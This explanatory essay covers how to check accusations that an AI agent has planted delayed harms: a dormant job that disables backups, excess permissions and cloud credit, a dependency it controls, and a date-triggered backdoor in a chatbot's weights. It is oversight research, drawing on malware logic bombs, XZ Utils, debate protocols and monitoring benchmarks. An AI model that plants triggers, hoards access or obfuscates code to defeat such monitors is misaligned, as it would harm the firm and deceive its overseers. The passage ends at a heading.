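# Verifying accusations of harm that would appear only after a long delay

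## What an accusation of delayed harm claims, and why delay makes it hard to check

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to act on other software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that such agents increasingly work with only occasional human oversight. One proposed remedy is to have other AI systems monitor them. A watchdog is an AI system assigned to report dangerous behaviour by another AI system, called the accused system. The evaluator is the person or panel, possibly with AI help, who decides whether the report is true.

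In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) used the word "watchdog" in roughly this sense and identified the arrangement's weak point as the "difficulty of adjudication". If one AI flags another as deceptive, people still have to work out which one is deceiving them. He thought this could be fairly easy where an objective measure exists. For example, if an AI claims to have found an input that makes another system misbehave, anyone can try the input and see whether it does.

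A delayed-harm accusation is a claim that a present action will cause harm months or years later, so no one can observe the harm yet. Few experiments have studied such accusations. Most of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as software security, economics, medicine and forecasting research, and it applies only partly.

### The hope that checking is easier than accusing

The case for watchdogs is that a problem can be much harder to find than to confirm. No human evaluator can find one bad line among millions, but confirming the line once somebody has pointed to it may take ten minutes. Research on *scalable oversight* tries to use this difference. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes its question as whether a limited overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment*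 (2023), lists "evaluation is always easier than generation" among the assumptions on which the field depends, and credits it to Leike and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a Cold Takes companion to Karnofsky's essay, imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The hope is that the candidates will criticise one another so thoroughly that the child need only "verify basic factual claims". The essay concedes that the adults' arguments might also become too hard for the child to judge. An evaluator's ability to check an accusation therefore depends largely on how much of it comes down to basic factual claims.

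*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a stricter standard for checking, under which a verifier must be sound (what it accepts is true), efficient (checking takes far less work than producing the claim) and robust (a system trained to get false claims past it cannot do so reliably). According to the paper, such verifiers exist today only for formal matters like proofs, program execution and game rules, and every substitute, including human raters, fails under enough pressure. That claim is sweeping, but there is a real difference between asking whether a script contains a certain command, which can be checked by reading the script, and asking whether a firm will need its backups the winter after next.

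Even questions about software cannot always be answered. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal on deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For simple feed-forward neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases quickly. For systems able to run any program, it is undecidable, so no procedure always returns a correct answer. The paper notes that these are worst-case results, and a forty-line script is far from the worst case. However, an accused system with something to hide has a reason to make its code harder to analyze.

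Time is a separate obstacle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts "easy" verification, where checking a result takes much less effort than understanding how it came about, with "shaky" verification, where the ability to make things has advanced further than the ability to check them. One example of the shaky kind is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. On that account, somebody had to observe the effects, which took time to appear, so better chemistry would not have helped.

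### An invented case and its five links

The following case is invented. A firm hands the upkeep of its software to an AI agent, which patches servers, updates libraries and writes small tools. Some months later a watchdog that reviews the agent's activity makes three accusations:

- (a) The agent has added a scheduled job that will disable the firm's backups in 14 months.
- (b) The agent is collecting access rights and cloud credit beyond what its tasks require, and will later use them against the firm.
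- (c) The agent has made many of the firm's services rely on a small package that it controls, and will later harm them through it.

The backup job is a *dormant change*, one that does nothing until a date or condition (its *trigger*) arrives. The package is a *seeded dependency*, a component placed so that other systems come to rely on it and can later be harmed through it.

Each of these accusations makes five claims, and it fails if any one of them is false. The claims are that something is true now (the present fact); that it will still be true when it matters (persistence); that a date, a condition or a later decision by the accused system will set it off (the trigger); that damage will follow (the harm); and that the damage would not have happened otherwise (the comparison). The table shows how far an evaluator could check each claim today.

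| Link | (a) Backup job | (b) Access and credit | (c) Shared package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Yes: read the schedule and the script | Yes: list the rights and credit and set them against the tasks | Yes: count the services that load it and see who can publish new versions |
| Persistence | In part: find out whether rebuilds or reviews clear old jobs | In part: look for expiry dates | In part: estimate the work of replacing it |
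| Trigger | Yes: the date stands in the script | No: the agent has still to decide to use them | No: the agent has still to publish a harmful version |
| Harm | In part: run the job on a copy; whether anyone will need a backup stays open | No: the accusation names no particular damage | In part: list the services within reach; what a bad version would do stays open |
| Comparison | In part: look for other things that would stop the backups | In part: compare a human administrator's account | In part: look at the package the services would otherwise load |

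The backup job is the easiest of the three to evaluate, because whoever wrote it had to specify when it would run and what it would do. Access and credit are much harder. An agent's present access is easy enough to check if the firm follows *least privilege*, the security practice of giving an agent only the permissions its tasks require. Qi and colleagues include this practice in their outline of an agent's basic parts, and it gives the evaluator a list to compare against. But the alleged harm depends on a decision the agent may not have taken yet, which a permission log would not record.

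*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that an overseer may verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation that someone else chose for strategic reasons. Suppose the watchdog reports that the agent holds forty permissions it has not used since spring. A careful evaluator could confirm this, but the same may be true of every busy administrator in the building, so the unused permissions may not be a sign of planned harm.

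The package is somewhere between the other two. An evaluator can count exactly how many services a bad version would reach, but the count gives no information about whether a bad version will ever appear.

The harm happens only if every link in the chain holds, so its probability is the product of the links' probabilities. The figures here for the backup job are invented but plausible. The evaluator has read the script and is 99% sure it does what the watchdog says. About 3% of the firm's scheduled jobs vanish each month as people rebuild servers and tidy up, so a job has a 65% chance of lasting 14 months (0.97 multiplied by itself 14 times). If it lasts, it has a 95% chance of running properly. That gives a 61% chance that the backups are turned off. If there is then a 30% chance that the firm needs a backup before anyone notices, the chance of lost data is 18%.

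Whether the accusation is true depends on how the harm is worded. It is probably true if the harm is "the backups will stop" but probably false if the harm is "the firm will lose data", even though no sensible firm would leave the job in place. The watchdog picks the wording, which gives it some control over how its claims will look later. An evaluator should therefore want the harm stated precisely, with a probability, before checking the accusation.

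The risk that the agent's action adds is the chance of the harm with the action minus the chance without it. If the services would otherwise have loaded an outsider's package that was just as exposed, the seeded dependency may have changed who could do the damage without much changing how likely the damage is.

### Foresight and hindsight

If the backup job were due to run tonight, the evaluator could skip the table, take an extra copy of the data and check the result in the morning. With a 14-month delay, the evaluator has to rely on a judgment made from today's facts, which is a poor replacement for seeing the result. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which describes a way to train forecasting models on events that have since been settled, explains that an AI judge reviews the same information the forecaster had and can pass on its own biases. The outcome adds information that nobody could have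 had when the forecast was made. By the same reasoning, more opinions on the backup job may well catch a mistake in the first one, but they cannot establish what the job will do because they all rely on today's facts.

Waiting does not fully solve this problem. If the firm deletes the job, as it probably should, it will never see what the job would have done, and the accusation will never be settled. If the firm leaves the job in place and loses its data, it still won't know whether it would have lost the data without the job.

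Judging an action before its consequences occur is *foresight evaluation*. Judging it after its consequences, real or simulated, have been seen is *hindsight evaluation*. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the pair a formal definition for a simpler situation, in which a person takes advice from a chatbot and then acts on it. Let U be the person's utility over the period after the conversation, s the state of the world, and z the person's state of mind when the conversation ends. Then:

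- foresight value = the expected value of U, with s drawn from the person's own beliefs given z;
- hindsight value = the expected value of U, with s drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where s comes from. But the chatbot helped to produce z, so it can raise the foresight value, though not the hindsight value, by changing what the person believes without changing anything else in the world.

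Liang and colleagues showed the effect in a simulated shop, where a chatbot could see a table of products and their features but the customer could not. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying something that didn't meet the stated requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one exchange, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

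A larger language model played both the customers and the judges in these training runs, and shopping is a long way from sabotage, so the size of the effect says little about watchdogs. The mechanism is what carries over, and in an accusation it can work from both sides. The watchdog can make the future look dark and the accused system can make it look bright, and an evaluator limited to foresight has only beliefs that the two of them have helped to form. Some schemes for settling such disputes assume that at least one side is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that oversight matters most precisely when nobody knows whether to trust any of the models. (Hindsight has dangers of its own, and researchers disagree about which kind of evaluation is safer to train AI systems on.)

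### How often a flag is right

Before examining a particular accusation, an evaluator can ask how often such accusations are true. The answer depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all monitored actions that are harmful.

Suppose that 1 action in 200 is harmful, and that the watchdog flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 20,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the watchdog flags 80 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 harmless actions. The evaluator receives 1,075 flags, of which 80, or about 7.4%, are right. Even if the watchdog is honest, the evaluator spends most of its time on false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

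Further evidence can raise the figure by an amount that depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 16, since 80% is 16 times 5%. Multiplying the odds that an action is harmful by this ratio gives the new odds. The odds start at 1 to 199, and the flag raises them to 16 to 199, or 0.08, which is the same 7.4% probability as before. If the evaluator then runs a test that comes out positive for 80% of true accusations and 15% of false ones, a positive result has a ratio of about 5.3. It raises the odds to 0.43 and the probability to about 30%. Starting from 7.4%, reaching an even chance would take a ratio of about 12, and reaching 90% would take about 112.

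Ratios multiply in this way only when each piece of evidence adds information that the earlier pieces didn't provide. A fluent explanation from the watchdog of why it raised the flag adds very little, because it can usually give one for flagging a harmless script too.

Confirming the present fact may also provide less evidence than it seems to. If 90% of the flagged agents that will go on to do harm hold access rights they do not need, and 60% of the harmless flagged agents do as well, then finding such rights has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This raises the probability that accusation (b) is true from 7.4% to only about 11%, even though the evaluator has verified everything that can be verified. Reading the script in accusation (a) is far more informative, because very few harmless jobs contain an instruction to switch off the backups on a date more than a year away.

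A developer can also change the watchdog. Karnofsky suggests training some watchdogs with especially heavy penalties for false alarms and others with especially heavy penalties for missed problems. If a watchdog of the first kind flagged 40% of harmful actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones, about two-thirds of its warnings would be correct, but it would miss 60 of the 100 harmful actions. Karnofsky thinks a few warnings from such a watchdog could be enough to catch a threat even when people are bad at judging warnings, whereas a watchdog prone to false alarms becomes more useful as people get better at judging them.

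This arithmetic assumes the error rates are known, but they are hard to measure for delayed harms. Checking that a watchdog catches 80% of harmful actions requires a list of the harmful actions. If a harm is 14 months away, that list won't exist for 14 months, and by then the firm may well have replaced both the watchdog and the agent. The 5% false-alarm rate is no easier to measure. If the firm undoes whatever the watchdog flags, it never learns which flags were false, and a dormant change that the watchdog missed looks like harmless software until it runs.

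This uncertainty greatly affects how often a flag is right. If the watchdog flags 10% of harmless actions instead of 5%, a flag is right about 3.9% of the time, and if it flags 1%, about 29%. Developers can roughly estimate the error rates by planting delayed harms and counting how many the watchdog reports, but this only measures its performance on harms that people thought to plant.

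## Inspecting what is already in place: dormant code, seeded dependencies and accumulated resources

An evaluator can sometimes confirm an accusation of delayed harm years before the harm would appear, because the mechanism that would cause it already exists and can be inspected. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from software security, where the suspects have been people.

### Nine packages with dates in 2027 and 2028

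NuGet is a public registry from which programmers who use Microsoft's .NET platform download ready-made components called packages. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025), written for the security firm Socket, describes nine packages that a single account published there in 2023 and 2024. Most help a program work with a database, and they do that job properly. Each package contains about twenty harmful lines among thousands of lines of useful code.

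In the database packages, the harmful code runs on every query and compares the current date with a date stored in the code. It does nothing until that date, after which each query has roughly a 20% chance of shutting down the whole application. One package uses 8 August 2027 and several others use 29 November 2028, so all of these dates are still in the future as of October 2026.

Inspectors can work out what the code will do without waiting for the trigger dates. Each query has a 20% chance of crashing the application, so the probability that it survives n queries is 0.8^n, or about 1% after 20 queries. Pandya calculates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds. There is no obvious legitimate reason for a database tool to start randomly crashing its host application from a particular day, although legitimate programs do check the date for many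 other reasons, such as expiring licences.

The code does not show who wrote it or why. The account name was an alias, and the author's name varied from package to package. Pandya takes the alias and some Chinese-language comments as signs that the author may be Chinese, but this evidence is weak because anyone can write a comment in Chinese.

The amount of damage is unknown too. The nine packages were downloaded 9,488 times in total, but one firm's automated systems can download a package many times, and some downloads never reach a working product. The packages were still on the registry when Pandya wrote. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that they have since been removed, but removing them does not affect copies that firms had already installed.

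Reading the code probably gave a better answer than waiting would have. Pandya points out that the crashes would look like random faults, and that the people who installed the packages might have changed jobs by the time the crashes began. A firm could be harmed in 2028 and never learn the cause.

One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, is for software that controls industrial machinery, and it could shut down its host from the moment of installation until June 2028. It also had a second mechanism that lay dormant for 30 to 90 minutes, long enough to get through a quick test, and then made about 80% of the commands sent to the machinery fail without an error message. This is useful evidence about the other eight packages. Because the same account published a package that was already causing harm, the argument that the odd date checks in its database packages were left over from a test is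 much weaker.

Socket sells tools that detect this kind of code, which is a reason to discount its description of how dangerous the packages were. But it published the relevant lines, so other programmers can check them. The packages had been public for at least ten months before Socket reported them, and confirming the report takes only a few minutes. The case for watchdogs rests on problems like this being much slower to find than to confirm.

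### Searching a program for triggers

Researchers have tried for about two decades to automate the search for dormant code. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2008) describes how analysts usually worked until then. They ran a suspicious program on an isolated machine, saw nothing happen, guessed which condition to change and tried again, until they triggered the hidden behavior or gave up. Guessing is unlikely to work on the chapter's main example, a program that attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. Someone who ran it at a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of seeing the attack.

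Their system, MineSweeper, works through the program as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the kinds of input that might serve as a trigger, such as the clock.
2. MineSweeper runs the program but treats the clock reading as an unknown, like x in an algebra problem. Instructions that don't depend on the clock run normally.
3. Whenever the program could go two ways depending on the unknown, MineSweeper writes down the condition for each. In the example, the conditions that lead to the attack are that the month is 11, the day 9, the hour 10 and the minute 6.
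4. A *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, either finds a suitable time or shows that the path is impossible.
5. MineSweeper gives the program that time on an isolated machine, and the analyst watches what it does.

MineSweeper usually completed the whole process in less than 30 minutes on several real pieces of malware, without needing the source code. The solver sometimes took too long on a path, so MineSweeper gave up on that path and tried others, which meant it could miss a trigger.

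With MineSweeper, a person must still decide whether the behaviour it uncovers is malicious. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool meant to automate that decision for Android apps. The tool analyses an app's code without running it. It works out which values come from the clock, the phone's location or incoming text messages, and finds the conditions that compare such a value with a constant written in the code. It then checks whether the instructions that run only when the condition holds call a function on a list of sensitive operations. If they do, the tool flags the condition as a possible *logic bomb*, the security term for malicious code that waits for a condition. The reported false-alarm rate was about 0.3%.

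A larger test did not reproduce that figure. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt the tool from its published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing four-fifths of them and flagged 99,651. They identified false alarms using VirusTotal, a service that submits a file to dozens of antivirus programs. If one antivirus detection was enough to count an app as malicious, 17.2% of the apps analyzed were false alarms. Under the strictest definition, 24.6% were.

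These rates understate the problem for an evaluator, because they are shares of all apps and the evaluator sees only the flagged ones. No antivirus program had identified 69,822 of the 99,651 flagged apps as malicious, so about 70% of the flags were wrong even under the most generous definition of malicious. Some of the remaining apps may have been malicious for reasons unrelated to the condition the tool flagged.

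The tool went wrong mainly because legitimate programs contain many triggers. About 98% of the conditions it detected involved time, which apps check constantly. The list of sensitive operations was also very broad, and in one experiment the function that puts text on the screen accounted for about 13% of the suspected logic bombs. Some harmless apps would look suspicious even to a person. One flagged app waits for a secret word in a text message, as spyware might, but students install it to cheat in exams by having the phone vibrate with a friend's answers.

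Samhi and Bartel could cut false alarms to roughly 0.3% by deleting more than 90% of the list of sensitive operations. The tool then missed 70% to 95% of malicious apps, compared with 46% with the full list. They counted every unflagged malicious app as a miss, even if it had no logic bomb, so the true miss rates may be lower, but the trade-off is severe.

They were much more positive about the tool for directing a person's attention. When they examined 200 apps by hand, the tool's output led them to the malicious code in less than two minutes on average. A later paper, *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*, also treats triggers mainly as a good place to start looking for the malicious part of an app. At two minutes each, an evaluator could check all 1,075 flags from the earlier base-rate example in about 36 hours, which is tedious but possible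 for a firm with 20,000 actions to monitor.

Newer tools have improved on this only partly. *Difuzer* (2021) looks for triggers that are unusual compared with those in ordinary apps. Of its 102 detections, 30 were real logic bombs and 72 were wrong. TriggerScope's method found only two of those 30 and was wrong in 35 of its 37 detections. *TriggerZoo* (2022) tested both tools on apps in which researchers had inserted logic bombs and harmless triggers, so the correct answers were known. The results were in line with the earlier ones.

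Language models can now read code and judge its purpose, the step at which older tools failed. *MalTotal* (2026), a scanner built on such models, still performed strongly on 260 malicious packages that appeared after the models' release and so could not have been in their training data. However, *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) warns that such detectors can invent things and give inconsistent verdicts. Both papers deal with malicious packages in general. Packages with a dormant trigger may be harder to detect, because so much of what they do is harmless.

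### Why no procedure can decide every case

Brumley and colleagues note that fully automatic trigger analysis of all programs is undecidable. To see why, suppose a firm had a checker that could correctly determine whether any given program would ever delete the firm's backups. For any program P that never touches the backups, the firm could write a new program that runs P and then deletes them. The new program would delete the backups if and only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

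The proof rules out a single procedure that is always right about every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "I can't tell" and is right the rest of the time. When MineSweeper finds a time at which a program attacks a website, anyone can confirm the result by setting the clock to that time and watching what the program does. The backup script in accusation (a) is even easier to check because it has only a few possible paths.

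Code deliberately made hard to analyze is a bigger problem in practice. Samhi and Bartel found that analysis time grew roughly exponentially with the number of branches and objects in an app, so a malicious developer could add useless ones until the tool ran out of time. Unlike an app store, a firm decides what its own agent may install, so it can refuse any maintenance script that its tools cannot analyze completely. This would be a reasonable rule for small scripts, though perhaps not for a large library that the firm already depends on.

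### Seeded dependencies: the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a *backdoor*, a hidden way in, in the two newest releases of XZ Utils. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service. The person or group responsible, using the name Jia Tan, had been contributing to the project since 2021 and had become one of its maintainers, with the right to publish new versions. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached test editions of several Linux distributions but not the stable editions that most organisations run.

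The case shows how much an evaluator can learn from *provenance*, the record of where a component came from and how it was built. The published release contained a build instruction that was missing from the project's public source code. This instruction extracted the harmful code from files presented as damaged test samples. Comparing the release with the source would have exposed the difference, even if the attacker had waited years to use the code. However, releases of this kind often contain extra files generated by build tools, so a difference alone would not have looked very suspicious. Checking the digital signature would not have helped, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer and the signature was genuine.

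The maintainer's history is similarly damning in hindsight. A newcomer offers useful fixes for two years, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, press the overworked volunteer in charge to hand over some control. But a great deal of free software survives because new volunteers take over from tired ones, and nearly all of them have no hidden motive. One known case gives little idea of how often such a newcomer is malicious.

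Suppose a watchdog had accused Jia Tan in the spring of 2023. An evaluator could have confirmed that this person could publish new versions and that a vast number of systems would load them. But the attacker did not add the backdoor until February 2024, so inspection could not have shown that the accusation was true. Accusation (c), about the package that the firm's AI agent controls, is at the same stage.

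Once the backdoor was in place, reading the code worked better than running it. The backdoor responded only to messages signed with the attacker's key. No solver could realistically have produced such a message, and running the software with its clock moved forward would have shown nothing. Researchers who took the code apart could still see that it would execute the attacker's commands. An evaluator can therefore confirm what dormant code would do without being able to trigger it.

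The equivalent checks for the firm's package are to rebuild it from source and compare the result with the version in use, list everyone who can publish an update, and ask why the agent wrote its own package when an established one was available. The agent's good record should count for less than a person's, because an AI agent that maintains software all day builds up such a record simply by doing its job, while Jia Tan had to put in two years of real work to earn trust.

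### An inventory of rights, funds and dependents

Accusation (b) offers no code to read, because the agent is merely accumulating access rights and cloud credit. The evaluator can still make an inventory of everything the agent controls and compare each item with what its tasks require. It might look like this for the invented firm:

| What the agent holds | What its tasks need | Surplus | Possible innocent explanation |
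|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on 30 servers | Rights on the 22 it patches | 8 servers | It helped to move data off the other 8 last year |
| $12,000 in cloud credit | About $2,000 a month | Five months' spending beyond this month's | Buying in bulk earned a discount |
| The right to create new accounts | Nothing at present | The whole right | It set up accounts for new staff in the spring |
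| A package that 60 services load | Functions that 15 of them use | 45 services | The agent copied a standard template |

The inventory does establish some facts. If the watchdog had claimed that the agent held rights on 300 servers, the evaluator would know the watchdog was wrong. But an honest agent could explain every surplus in the table, and some of those explanations are probably true.

Access and money are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent that wants to do its job well has some reason to keep spare capacity, just as a saboteur does. People also write task descriptions loosely, which makes it hard to say exactly what a task requires.

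The evaluator can learn more from each item by asking how the agent came to have it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI agent's potentially unsafe action was necessary, whether it was reversible, and whether the agent acknowledged the risk. The same questions suit an inventory. A right that the agent openly requested, and that the firm can withdraw in a minute, is less worrying than one that the agent acquired indirectly and never mentioned.

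The firm can also withdraw the agent's rights on the eight surplus servers and see whether it regains them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the flagged agents that will go on to do harm would quietly regain the rights by another route, but only 1% of the harmless flagged agents would. Regaining the rights then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and it raises the probability that the accusation is true from 7.4% to about 62%. If the agent accepts the loss, the probability falls only to about 6%, because most harmful agents would accept it too, and a patient one would have good reason to.

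### Finding the harmful step in a long run

To find out how an agent acquired its rights, the evaluator has to read the record of its work, which can run to hundreds of steps. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 such records from software engineering, work at a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Developers usually judge an agent by whether it completes the task, so a run can count as a success even if it caused serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run counted as solved because the agent finished the project.

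This is an everyday kind of delayed harm, since the owner might not look for the experiment until much later. An audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Searching for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions. AI judges made these assessments, and two of them disagreed more about safety than about other questions, so the count is approximate.

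Rahman and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the step at which a failed run first went wrong. Human annotators had already marked that step. The best of six models identified it exactly in 27% of the software engineering runs and 32% of the terminal runs. On the biological runs, which were much shorter, the best model reached 63%. One model came within three steps of the mistake in almost half of the software engineering runs.

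The models also differed in how readily they flagged mistakes. When the task was only to detect whether a software engineering run contained a mistake, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the bad runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, and about a third of its alarms were false. Rahman and colleagues trained a far smaller model on the annotated mistakes. It located mistakes more accurately than the large general-purpose models did, even in biological runs, which its training did not include. This suggests that better training could fix part of the problem.

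These results are more relevant to the watchdog's job than to the evaluator's, because the models had to search a whole run without a hint, whereas an accusation should name the step. The mistakes were also mostly ordinary errors, and an agent that wanted to hide a harmful step would presumably make it harder to find.

A second set of tests comes closer to a deliberately hidden change. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built AgentMonBench, a benchmark that includes 100 software projects with five altered behaviours in each. Every alteration contradicts the project's documentation, yet the project still passes all its existing tests. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct instead accepts answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its scores mean.

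Eight AI models, several of them newer than those in the previous study, had to find the alterations and explain them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores for understanding what had changed ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Sun and colleagues then gave the models a map of the code that grouped related pieces of evidence and linked each to its source. The map usually helped, but more with finding the alterations than with understanding them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for locating the altered lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67, while the score for understanding the change stayed at 0.60. An evaluator who receives the right forty lines from a watchdog may also have difficulty understanding them.

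In another part of the benchmark, models read real conversations between programmers and AI agents and had to point out decisions that the user ought to check. They did worse on longer records. Averaged over three models, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases for the shortest third of the records and 42% for the longest third. Sun and colleagues add that a decision can be worth checking and still be reasonable. Even a model with a perfect score would therefore give an evaluator only a list of things to ask about, without ruling out innocent explanations.

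### When the change is in a model's weights

All of these methods work only if the evaluator can read the dormant change. Suppose the firm's agent also retrains the firm's customer-service chatbot, and the watchdog says the agent has taught it to leak customer data from January 2028 onwards. A chatbot's behaviour comes from its *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The date isn't written anywhere in the weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how the chatbot will behave when that date arrives.

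Such a change is technically possible. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the context changed, for example when their instructions mentioned a different year. The paper notes that models like these can pass standard safety tests.

Researchers have made some progress towards finding the triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on models with planted triggers. One was a version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment" and otherwise behaves normally. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour.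 Another model ignored its safety training when a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* was placed around the prompt. The method suggested role-play as an old-fashioned character, but again its suggestions did not make the model misbehave.

An evaluator would learn a good deal from such a result. If the watchdog had said that the trigger concerned deployment, the method would have supported that claim without being given the answer in advance. But the evaluator still couldn't make the model misbehave on demand, which is what would convince a sceptic. The result is also less informative the more often the method finds suspicious-looking themes in models with nothing wrong with them.

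Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets a model to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, searches them for recurring text, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model. Its developers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers, offers no guarantee, and could miss a trigger that varies with the context. A date might be written in many ways, so accusations about the future may be an especially hard case.

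A trigger is easier to notice while it is working. The same paper cites experiments in which a simple detector used a model's internal activity to identify when the model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary case, the detector would have ranked the triggered one as more suspicious more than 99% of the time, and building it did not require knowing the trigger. The result may not hold if the model's trainer knew about the detector and trained the model to evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words, also found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the switch, so finding a sign of the trigger does not necessarily reveal how the trigger works.

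A detector of this kind could raise an alarm about the chatbot in January 2028, perhaps early enough to block the leak. It would give the evaluator very little evidence today, because there is no unusual activity to detect until something activates the trigger.

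## Arguing a long prediction down to one step that can be checked

An evaluator can inspect what an agent has put in place, but an accusation of delayed harm also includes claims about months of later events, which no evaluator has time to work through in full. The watchdog and the accused system can reduce the work by finding the exact point where their accounts diverge, so that the evaluator only has to judge that point.

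### Halving a disputed computation

The method is exact when the dispute is about the result of a long computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client who hires several powerful servers to run a program that the client's own computer is too weak to run. If two servers report different results, the client acts as referee:

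1. The referee asks both servers for the state of the computation halfway through, meaning everything in the program's memory at that moment. To avoid sending the whole memory, each server sends a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the state. In practice nobody can find two different states with the same hash.
2. If the hashes match, the servers first disagree somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the disagreement began in the first half.
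3. The referee halves the disputed stretch again and continues until one step is left. The servers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The referee carries out that one step and sees which server got it wrong.

A million steps take about 20 rounds, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A billion steps take only 30. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) uses essentially the same search to settle disputes about computations on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

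The client is sure to get the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. If every server is dishonest, catching one of them does not make another's result correct. Canetti and colleagues also built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on live cloud services.

Each state follows mechanically from the one before, so a record with one wrong step does not support its result, and finding that step is enough to decide the dispute. Parts of a delayed-harm accusation have this form. Suppose the watchdog and the agent each run a year of scheduled maintenance on identical copies of a server, with the clock moved forward, and disagree about whether the backups survive. The evaluator could find the first step at which the two runs differ without repeating either run.

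### Debate between AI systems

Most accusations also depend on judgments that a computer cannot settle by executing an instruction. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. In their mathematical model, a judge with limited time can settle questions that would take exponentially long to work through in full. The model assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper's only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits.

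Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power. Their simplest protocol also uses halving. One debater states the state of the working at its midpoint, the other chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until a single step remains for the judge. They proved that the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the working is, and that an honest debater needs only modest computing power to win, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited.

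In a stronger version, one debater writes out every step of its working and the other points to the mistake. This version allows *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. A lying debater then has to keep its answers consistent with its other copy's without knowing what that copy said.

People sometimes disagree, so another version uses probabilities. In an example from Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If its opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

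Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. In the backup example, if the job's chance of surviving each month were 96% instead of 97%, its chance of lasting 14 months would fall from 65% to 56%, so an error of one percentage point would grow to about nine. The proof therefore limits this growth to a factor of K, and the number of human judgments grows with K². The referee reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that rate.

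The number of human judgments needed is fixed but can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the referee would need roughly 20 million samples of human judgment to check one disputed step, even when K is 1. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version would have to use far fewer samples.

### Narrowing accusation (c) to one file

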